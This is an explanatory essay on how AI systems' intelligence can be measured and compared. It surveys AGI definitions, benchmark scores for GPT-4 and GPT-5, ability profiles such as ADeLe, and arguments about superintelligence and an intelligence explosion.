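Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we can currently test meaningfully. He also calls the value of one range over another "entirely subjective". His argument supports using human tasks as the range, but it doesn't determine how much each task should count. The mathematician and the manager could both use his formula and enter different values for proofs and customer support.

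### The ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies both a range of tasks and a reference group. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The range comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analysis of mental tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as working memory, and many narrower ones.

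Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into a score based on ten abilities. Each ability counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. They published scores for GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
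| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and using it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images | 0% | 4% |
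| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 is ahead on seven abilities and level on the other three, so it dominates GPT-4.

The weights affect how close GPT-5 seems to an educated adult. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that cannot store new memories loses only a tenth of the marks, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind. If GPT-5 kept its score of 57% on one half of the test and scored zero on a physical half, its total would be 28.5%.

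In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) reduce the theory's ten abilities to two (reasoning in new situations and acquired knowledge) to study how AI might affect human thinking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that testers still have to decide what weights to use, how to adapt human tests for machines and how to combine the results, and argues that they should disclose these choices.

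A different objection, made in the forum post *a bad definition of agi*, is that the list leaves something out. If a hairdresser gave you exactly the haircut you asked for and then told you that you looked awful, you probably wouldn't think they were an intelligent hairdresser. The post compares this to the odd behaviour of language models, but says that nobody has precisely defined what the models lack. Until someone does, it is hard to add the missing ability to the list or to test whether one system has more of it than another.

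The definition describes kinds of task but has no fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a system by hand with the best tests available. Developers therefore can't simply train a model on the questions, but two testers who choose different questions might get different total scores.

The published scores are also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) includes some newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but uses their scores on other benchmarks rather than on the ten abilities. We therefore can't assume that today's leading models would also get zero for long-term memory storage.

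### Wang on improvement and purpose

Wang agrees with Chollet that intelligence is closer to the ability to acquire skills than to the skills themselves. He suggests looking at how quickly a system's score rises with experience. An ordinary computer program gives the same answers however often we run it, so its score may be high but never rises. Most machine-learning systems improve during training and then level off. Wang thinks an intelligent system should keep adapting for as long as it runs.

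If one system's score rises from 20 to 60 over a month while another's stays at 80, the second is more skilled, but the first is more intelligent in Wang's sense. To see this, we need to know their starting scores as well as their final ones. Wang thinks we can often judge people's intelligence by their skills because people begin life with fairly similar abilities, while AI systems may start at almost any level.

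Wang also argues that it makes no sense to compare the intelligence of systems built with very different aims. Some researchers try to copy the structure of the brain, some to imitate human behaviour, and others to solve hard practical problems. A business could still compare their systems at a particular job, but it would be comparing skill rather than intelligence.

Wang's argument seems too strict. We can compare the speeds of a lorry and a racing car, although engineers designed only one to be fast. Once we state the tasks and conditions, the builders' aims don't change the result. The argument gives the builders of the losing system a good reason to say they had a different aim, but it doesn't show that the comparison is meaningless.

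Wang proposes scoring systems that share a definition of intelligence by the percentage of the other systems each one beats. If ten better systems appear, a system's score will fall even though it hasn't changed, but its rank among the older systems will stay the same.

### Adaptability instead of generality

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should stop aiming for AGI. The group, which includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thinks AGI is a mistaken idea because not even people are generally intelligent. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. He is much worse than the best chess programs, and we call him good at chess because we compare him with other people.

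As a replacement, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They also expect specialised systems to do better than general ones, since a system that only has to predict protein shapes doesn't need to devote resources to learning to fold laundry.

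Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to the argument about human intelligence in December 2025. He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to do well in every computable environment. According to Hassabis, brains are extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think we feel general because we can't see our blind spots.

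Hassabis and his critics could both be right, because he is describing what a brain could do with unlimited resources and they are describing what it can do with the resources it has. This is a good reason to state resource limits along with the range of tasks. The disagreement matters less when comparing AI systems, because people who disagree about how general humans are can still agree about which of two systems learns faster.

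SAI resembles Chollet's measure, but it is about how fast a system adapts, whereas Chollet's is about how efficiently it learns. A program that plays millions of games of chess against itself in a day may become very strong sooner than a child who plays a few games a week for years. But the child learns more from each game, so Chollet's measure could favour the child, depending on how much each of them knew at the start.

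The definition of SAI also doesn't specify which tasks count as useful. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards, but leave the choice to other work. Two people could therefore accept the definition and still disagree about whether an AI that specializes in proteins is ahead of one that specializes in laundry.

### What the relativity theorems assume

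In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to prove that claims about AGI have no definite meaning without a stated range of tasks. In this framework, anyone who calls a system AGI must specify a set of tasks, how likely each is to come up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use, including outside tools. The system must then satisfy nine conditions, such as adapting to new tasks and benefiting from earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the requirement to specify resources.

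The first theorem is that the same system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. To prove it, Majumdar imagines one mix containing only a task the system does well and another containing only a task it does badly. Few people would accept a single task as a test of general intelligence, and the proof doesn't show that a system could be AGI for one broad, sensible mix and not for another.

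Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can stop a system from being AGI. The proof assumes that the system fails at least one task, and works only if the change is larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose AGI may fail up to 5% of the time. A system that never fails on the current mix would stop being AGI only if more than 5% of the mix is replaced with tasks it can't do. If it already fails 4% of the time, replacing slightly more than 1% is enough. Small changes therefore matter mainly for systems close to the limit, as with any pass mark.

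A theorem about robustness has a mistake in its last step. Majumdar claims that a system isn't robust if some change, such as rewording the questions, makes it noticeably worse on any share of the tasks, however small. This follows only if the definition of robustness allows no such cases. If the definition allows them on up to 5% of the tasks, and rewording makes the system noticeably worse on 1%, the system still counts as robust.

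If we allow every weighting of a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar takes this result to rule out AGI that doesn't depend on the weighting. But the result rules this out only for systems that fail at least one task, because a system that passes every task passes under every weighting.

Majumdar argues that no program can examine the code of any AI system and always correctly decide whether the system is AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result that no general method can answer such questions about the behaviour of all programs. Majumdar assumes that the theorem still applies when the systems have limited resources. But if the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, we can run the system on all of them. For a longer list, we can test a random sample, which can give a good estimate but not certainty.

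These theorems are about whether a system passes a threshold, but comparisons between systems can be more stable. For example, in the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on any mix of the ten abilities.

### Who chooses the range

Stating the range of tasks answers the question for anyone who accepts that range, but someone still has to choose it. Chollet leaves open how valuable each task is, Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what counts as useful, and Majumdar lets people choose how likely each task is. Hendrycks and colleagues do choose a range, but others who start from the same psychological theory choose differently.

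This is a minor problem for the call centre manager. She can test both chatbots on a random sample of last year's calls, because those are the tasks she needs done. She still has to decide whether a call about a dangerous fault should count as much as one about a late refund, but nobody outside her company needs to agree with her.

No single person or organisation has the same authority over a public question, such as whether machines are becoming more intelligent than people. A company that sells coding tools and a union of nurses might propose very different ranges of tasks, both for good reasons. If they state their ranges, we can see where they disagree, but not which range we should use.

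People can also change the range during the argument. Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that he used a different list of ten requirements in the dispute over GPT-6 Astra. A person may have good reasons for changing their mind about a definition. But a company that chooses its range after seeing the results can pick the tasks its system did well on, so it is better for testers to announce the range first.

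One might also object that the view allows too much. If any range of tasks will do, then Deep Blue was more intelligent than the world champion relative to chess, but most people would say only that it was better at chess. We seem to use "more intelligent" for fairly broad ranges or, as Chollet would insist, for learning and not just performance. This rules out some ranges as misuses of the word, but allows both the mathematician's and the manager's.

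People don't always need to agree on a range of tasks. They can list the ranges that someone seriously proposes and check whether the same system leads on each. If it does, they can agree on the comparison without choosing a range. Otherwise, they can state the range in the claim. For example, someone who prefers G can accept that F is better at answering the calls the manager gets in most months.

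## The view that there is no single ranking

Sceptics think the best we can do is compare systems over a stated range of tasks. They believe nothing further could settle which of two systems is more intelligent overall, so we should stop looking for a single ranking.

People give two reasons for thinking there is no single ranking, and they often confuse them. One is that intelligence has too many dimensions to combine without making arbitrary choices. The other is that choosing the dimensions means deciding what is valuable, which science can't do. Either reason could be true without the other. People who shared all their values might still have no principled way to combine thousands of abilities. And even if they were comparing only two abilities, such as proving theorems and handling customer support, people might disagree about which matters more.

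### Countless goals and no privileged weights

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model. In this model, AI progresses along a single scale from narrow systems to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. People who predict an "intelligence explosion" also rely on this model, because intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a single quantity.

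They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system's intelligence is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment. Generality comes in degrees, because even a very simple system will achieve some goals in some environments, while no finite system will achieve every goal in all of them. These degrees vary along a huge number of dimensions.

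To turn all of this into one number, we would have to sort goals and environments into types, weight each type, score the system on each, and combine the scores. We might also want a serious weakness to lower the total, however well the system does elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such choices would be arbitrary. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

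Chollet avoids some of these choices by limiting the range to human tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and ask why apes aren't the standard. Judging apes by spelling is as unfair as judging humans by how well they do in the sea compared with dolphins. If we try to be fair to every species and machine by weighting all tasks neutrally, we are back to choosing between Model X and Model Y.

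They also doubt that one underlying ability could provide a single ranking. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers found when they tried to build machines to do it. But it isn't clear that this skill and verbal puzzle-solving depend on the same ability. IQ scores may be a guide to broader abilities in people, but the same may not be true for other animals or machines.

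### Savant systems and strange intelligence

AI systems are especially hard to place on a human scale because their strengths and weaknesses don't match ours. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Her examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have struggled with tasks as basic as counting.

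Schneider thinks AI may never pass through a stage of having an ordinary person's abilities. Today's chatbots would have to get worse at some things, as well as better at others, to reach that stage. She warns that anyone who expects it to come before superintelligence might be caught off guard.

This alone doesn't refute the linear model, because a system could reach a human level overall with an unusual mix of abilities, just as two hikers can get three quarters of the way up a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and say that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

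They call AI a "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of typical humans. Familiarity depends on how closely something resembles us, either in what it does or in how it does it. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses in most respects, but they aren't necessarily more intelligent. Calling AI "strange" also avoids the word "savant", which many autistic people dislike because others have used it to stereotype them.

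### What one failure or one high score shows

If AI is strange, we should expect even very capable systems to make mistakes that few people would. For example, an image classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for people to see. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers making such mistakes were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people can't see. Some researchers had instead taken the mistakes as evidence that classifiers don't really learn the concepts behind their labels.

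Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these failures to optical illusions. People fall for illusions that might seem ridiculous to a creature immune to them, but we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. Similarly, they argue that although language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, this doesn't show that the models can do everything else we would expect of a person with the same score.

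They are right that one odd failure is little evidence about a system's overall ability, though it can disprove the claim that a system is better than people at everything. Their point about high scores needs qualifying, because AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A high score is therefore some reason to expect a model to beat other models elsewhere, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model compares with people.

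### Where arbitrary weights make no difference

Model Y may give different numbers from Model X without changing the order of any two systems. For example, the mathematician and the manager gave systems A, B and C different totals, but C came last both times. To show that a particular comparison is arbitrary, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would need a plausible Model Y that reverses it. No such model exists if one system dominates the other on everything that matters.

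They seem to accept that some comparisons can still be made. They say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If different measures of narrowness can agree even though none is uniquely correct, different measures of intelligence might sometimes agree too.

However, as Leike and Hutter's proof implies, dominance works only if we limit the tasks. Someone could always invent a task on which GPT-4 beats GPT-5, such as reproducing GPT-4's mistakes. We can reasonably ignore that task because nobody cares about it, but ignoring it is a judgement about what matters.

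Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single number loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". These correlations are often fairly strong among existing language models, so the loss may be modest when comparing one model with another. The loss is larger when comparing a model with a person, because their strengths can be very different. The argument therefore counts against a complete ranking of all intelligent beings, and against a single human level that machines will one day pass, but not against every claim that one system is more intelligent than another.

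### Intelligence as a term of approval

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a thick concept, a philosopher's term for a concept that, like health, both describes and evaluates. When researchers define intelligence precisely enough to measure it, they also decide which kinds of behaviour deserve approval.

Definitions of AGI contain many such decisions. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee, which requires a body. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, which rewards making money. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the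 models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so they were treating those abilities as less important than translation and writing code, for example.

Other choices are easier to miss. Testers usually examine one model working alone, although people solve many of their hardest problems in groups. Many definitions also treat intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. By that standard, a machine that filled the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that we could instead count as intelligence the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, including by objecting to bad instructions. Whether we want machines that can do this depends on our values.

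People who hold this view think a definition can depend on values and still be sound, but they object that researchers often present value choices as purely technical. For example, Google DeepMind's levels of AGI are meant to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But the best scale for assessing risks may not be the best for measuring progress, and someone has to decide which risks matter most.

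### Who should make the choices

*Unsocial Intelligence* recommends that the people whom AI will affect should help decide which kinds of machine intelligence are worth pursuing. They could do this without voting on every benchmark, through elected representatives or through citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue and advises politicians. The paper also favours ideas of intelligence that take account of the social setting in which a system works.

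Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it isn't enough for experts to disclose their values. They cite research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 89% of the government reviews in its Summary for Policymakers came from developed countries. Even if the panel explained exactly how it chose to count emissions, most readers couldn't work out what the results would have been under a method they preferred.

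Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, raise similar concerns about research goals. They think that sharing a word makes researchers seem to agree when they don't, and that vague goals lead to bad experiments. They also think researchers can put off hard decisions by calling a system "general" without saying what kind of generality they want. They argue that Legg and Hutter present universal intelligence as neutral when it is value-laden. They also worry that money and prestige lead researchers to chase top benchmark scores, and that the research excludes many of the people it affects.

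They propose that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. They also consider keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better, and admit they can't rule out a definition that avoids these problems. But they think a single unifying goal conflicts with having many, and that the term "AGI" would keep encouraging hype however carefully researchers defined it.

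This is an argument against AGI as a target, and someone who accepts it can still compare systems. A team that gave up on AGI to build software for reading X-rays would need to know which of two programs reads them better, and having a specific goal would make that comparison easier.

### An essentially contested concept

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept in 1956. Gallie thought that even people who fully understood words like "art" and "democracy" would never stop disagreeing about how to apply them, because such words combine description with approval.

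"Intelligence" meets several of Gallie's conditions. It expresses approval, it has many parts, new cases can change how people use it, and people on each side know that others dispute it. Gallie also required the rival groups to recognise a shared original example, and the paper leaves open whether they do. Humans are the obvious candidate, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that even humans are generally intelligent.

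The paper predicts from this partial fit that new evidence about what AI can do won't be enough to end the dispute over AGI. The exchange in *Nature* is consistent with that prediction. But people who disagree about what democracy requires can still agree that Norway is more democratic than North Korea.

Instead of offering another definition of AGI, the paper grades existing ones by how well they could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. A definition gets a grade of low, partial or high on each of five questions:

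- Could competent testers agree on whether a system meets it?
- Does it require ability across many different areas?
- Is it clear about whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it say whom or what the system must outperform?
- Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who can change it. The paper tried the method on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only under a definition based on task performance. However, the test relied on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The paper's single author also did all the grading, so we don't know whether other people would give the same grades.

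The paper doesn't combine the five grades into one score, because that would hide the disagreements it is meant to show. But the grades still place some definitions above others. OpenAI's charter definition gets "partial" on all five questions. A looser definition, on which AGI need only match or beat humans across some set of tasks, also gets "partial" on the first question, but it gets "low" on the next three, and its meaning isn't stable over time. The charter definition does at least as well on every question and better on most, so it ranks higher by these criteria without any need to weight the questions.

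### Measuring after the values are stated

A comparison can start from a value judgement and still have a factual result. If a hospital decides that missing a tumour is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, a test can show which of two systems does better by that standard. The Human Development Index works in a similar way. Its designers included health and education because these matter to people, and anyone can now calculate a country's score.

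This reply shows that a comparison that depends on values can be exact and factual, but not that other people have to accept those values. Unlike a manager weighting her own calls, a government that uses an intelligence scale to decide which systems to restrict applies its values to everyone, including people who had no say in them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a good case for wider participation in such decisions, although it may not produce agreement on one scale.

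Disagreements about values can also upset a ranking that no change in positive weights could reverse. Ranking by dominance works only if everyone agrees that more of each ability is better. Suppose two systems are equal except that one more often questions the goals it is given. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging goals will rank it higher, but someone who wants a machine to follow instructions may count the same behaviour as a fault. Few people would count solving proofs correctly as a fault, so this problem affects only some dimensions, but it is a reason to ask what people value before looking for dominance.

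### Reporting a profile

A tester who reports each ability separately doesn't have to choose how to weight them. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) points out that a profile of separate scores can show that one model is more accurate than another but also more suggestible, which a single ranking would hide.

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is a detailed attempt to build such profiles. It rates each question's demands and each model's abilities on the same scales, so that we can compare them. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *Nature* published the study in 2026.

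As a simplified example, suppose we know the abilities of systems A and B on three scales, shown below, and want to predict how each will do on a refund call and a proof.

| | Logical reasoning | Understanding text | Understanding people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ability of B | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Demands of the refund call | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Demands of the proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A will probably fail the refund call, which requires more understanding of people than A has, and B will probably fail the proof, which requires more logical reasoning than B has. The manager and the mathematician can each choose a system from the same table without deciding which is more intelligent.

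The real method has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. Each scale runs from level 0, for no demand, to level 5 and above, and each level has a written description and three example questions. A question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

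Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people had also rated, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings the people agreed on.

To find a model's ability on one scale, they use only questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3, so it would get about half of the questions at that level right, and more of the easier ones.

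This number is less sensitive than an average to the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. The calculation also uses only one model's results, so adding new models doesn't change the old models' abilities. The ADeLe Team criticises the Epoch Capabilities Index for lacking this independence and for reducing everything to one dimension.

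### How well profiles predict

The demand ratings can also predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a prediction program on the ratings and the model's past results. They measured the program's accuracy with AUROC, which is the chance that it gave a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5.

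On new questions from familiar tasks, the figures ranged from 0.775 to 0.882, depending on the model. On tasks new to the program, they ranged from 0.732 to 0.851. For GPT-4o, the figure fell only from 0.882 to 0.851. Other prediction methods did about as well at separating successes from failures on familiar tasks, but worse on unfamiliar ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the propensities of AI systems, also uses the ratings to predict the risk of an error before a model answers.

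These results are good evidence that the ratings contain useful information. They are less direct evidence for the 18 ability scores, because the programs learned from each model's detailed results rather than just comparing its abilities with a question's demands. Zhou and colleagues say the simple comparison can also be used to make predictions, but they recommend the trained programs.

The ratings also suggest that many benchmarks have poor construct validity. The ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the questions demanded, and found no overlap for nine of them. The standard was strict, because a benchmark counted as measuring an ability only if it had enough questions across the levels of that ability. Still, the result shows that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what belongs in a profile.

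ADeLe partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's worry that no way of dividing up intelligence is privileged. The ADeLe Team says that the initial list of dimensions is "not that relevant" as long as researchers test how well it predicts performance and select the most useful dimensions. These tests can show that one list is better than another for predicting performance on a given set of tasks, but people still have to choose the tasks and decide how much resolving a refund call matters compared with writing a proof.

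The choice of tasks also matters for ADeLe. Its first version covers only text, and most of its benchmarks require neither an understanding of other minds nor spatial reasoning. Someone who cares about robots or nursing could reasonably say that the profile leaves out much of what matters. The 15 models are also old now, and the team has called for new versions that cover more capable models and agents.

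Even a good profile often won't show which system is more intelligent. With 18 scales, a model that is far ahead on 17 but slightly behind on one does not dominate the other model.

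## The view that a rough comparison is enough

Most people would still say that the model far ahead on 17 of the 18 scales is more able. People who hold the fifth view think rough judgements like this are enough for many purposes, such as arguing about whether machines could far exceed human intelligence. We can ask whether a machine could beat people at nearly everything without first settling whether system A is more intelligent than system B.

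### Definitions that need no score

Arguments about superintelligence usually go back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) calls a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for any mind that is far better than people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Fritz isn't superintelligent by this definition, because it beats people only at chess.

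Both definitions compare the machine with people one ability at a time instead of adding abilities together, so they come close to requiring that it match or beat people on every ability. The mathematician and the call centre manager could therefore both accept such a claim without changing how much weight they give each ability.

The two definitions treat exceptions differently. A machine that beat everyone at everything except telling jokes would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but it might be a superintelligence in Bostrom's. Bostrom's definition is easier to satisfy, but someone has to decide which domains are of interest and how many exceptions are too many. Those choices matter mainly for borderline machines, because a machine that outperformed people in every domain anyone cared about would qualify under almost any choice.

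The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a stricter version in *Superintelligent*. It requires a machine to be either significantly better than all humans or as good as possible in every cognitive domain. The second option covers games like noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can't beat a careful child.

Words like "far" and "greatly" require some idea of what counts as a large gap within each domain. In chess, we might ask the machine to win 99 games out of 100 against the world champion. It is harder to say what a large lead in poetry would be. But we don't have to decide how much skill at chess is worth relative to skill at poetry.

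The definitions also don't rank every pair of machines. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes one kind of superintelligence that thinks very fast, another made of many smaller minds, and a third that can do things people can't do at all. The second kind is especially good at work that splits into separate parts. Two machines could therefore both be far ahead of us while neither was better than the other at everything.

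### Strength, grandmothers and Einstein

The blogger Scott Alexander defends loose concepts in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at tasks such as lifting weights, wrestling and gripping things. We use one word for all of these because a person who is better at one is nearly always better at the others. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at some and lose at others, and then there may be no answer to which of them is stronger. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but perhaps neither more nor less intelligent than Beethoven.

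Alexander accepts that such a concept can fail. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight, we should stop talking about strength. He thinks intelligence passes this test, because scores on the maths and verbal parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the grip strength of a person's two hands. The SAT is a favourable example, though, since mental tests in general correlate at only about 0.45 to 0.50.

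Given these correlations, the reliability of a rough comparison depends on the size of the gap. Suppose SAT scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, of 100 points on each part. A student who is 20 points ahead of a classmate in maths has about a 56% chance of also being ahead on the verbal part. With a lead of 200 points the chance is 93%, and with 300 points it is 99%. If the correlation were only 0.5, a lead of 300 points would give an 89% chance. A rough comparison is therefore reliable when the gap is large and the abilities are closely related, and less reliable as the gap or the correlation shrinks.

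In July 2023, when GPT-4 was the latest model he could consider, Alexander pointed out that it beat GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both parts of the SAT. GPT-5 has since continued the pattern, doing at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. Comparisons between models and people have worked less well, because a model can be far better than people at science questions but worse at picture puzzles. Alexander allows for this, expecting large enough models to be smarter than humans in many ways but perhaps not in every way, just as humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way.

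The "bitter lesson" in his title comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that AI systems built by adding computing power and data do better than systems into which experts have written their own understanding. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. Alexander takes the lesson as evidence that it helps to think of intelligence as something a system can have more of. It is good evidence that one method improves many abilities at once, but it doesn't show that they are one ability.

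### Hitting a small target

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tries to make the loose concept more precise, usually defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering the future towards preferred outcomes, as Deep Blue steers a chess game towards a win. "Cross-domain" rules out Deep Blue, bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes the engineer from natural selection, which also produces clever designs in many domains but takes far longer.

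On this account, a more intelligent system hits a smaller target. If one in a thousand possible bridges would be as good as mine, and only one in a million as good as yours, you have hit the smaller target. This makes sense within one domain, provided we agree on which bridges count as possible, but it doesn't provide a way to combine performance at bridge design with performance at chess.

Accounting for efficiency creates more problems for a rough comparison. According to *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky's 2008 post introducing the definition suggested dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it uses. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a child in the third year of school, and a phone that thinks like a child in the second year but uses a thousandth of the resources. If we score them 3 and 2 and divide by resources,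 the phone is more than 600 times as intelligent, although most people would say the supercomputer is more intelligent.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the same discussion that dividing by "resources" makes little sense, because a system has many different inputs and does many different tasks. He preferred to ask how its output on each task changes as each input changes, and he thought it hard to say which input is the "intelligence". Yudkowsky replied that output is hard to measure too, since an intelligent system often finds a way to skip the intermediate steps an economist would count. Both are reasonable objections to using a single number. A rough comparison can avoid the problem in clear cases, such as when one system gets better results in every domain while using no more of any resource, because then we don't have to divide anything.

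Yudkowsky doesn't rely on his definition either. He says that when discussing an intelligence explosion, we may do better to call intelligence the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that lets people play chess, price bonds and invent guns. He compares this to early scientists asking why fire is hot, who could simply point at the bright stuff coming off a heap of sticks. Defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist, would have built a mistaken theory into their question.

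Pointing to examples works well for defining fire because most fires are similar. Human brains have many different abilities, and a machine may have only some of them. But Yudkowsky is right that nobody can make a machine less powerful by defining a word. He mentions a definition on which a program "improves itself" only if its Kolmogorov complexity rises, which can happen only very slowly. A program that didn't meet this definition might still invent powerful technologies.

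### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass us at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers examines this argument closely in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts by assuming that every system has some measurable amount of intelligence, and defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Unlike Good's definition, this one compares distances between levels of intelligence.

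Chalmers then considers people who deny that there is any such thing as intelligence, or any single thing. He thinks the argument can do without it. In its place he puts two capacities, G and H. G could be programming ability, for example, and H some kind of reasoning that we care about. The argument then has three premises:

1. Any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
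2. We can create systems with more G than we have ourselves.
3. Large enough increases in G will always produce some increase in H.

If these are true and nothing gets in the way, G will rise far above human levels, and H will rise with it.

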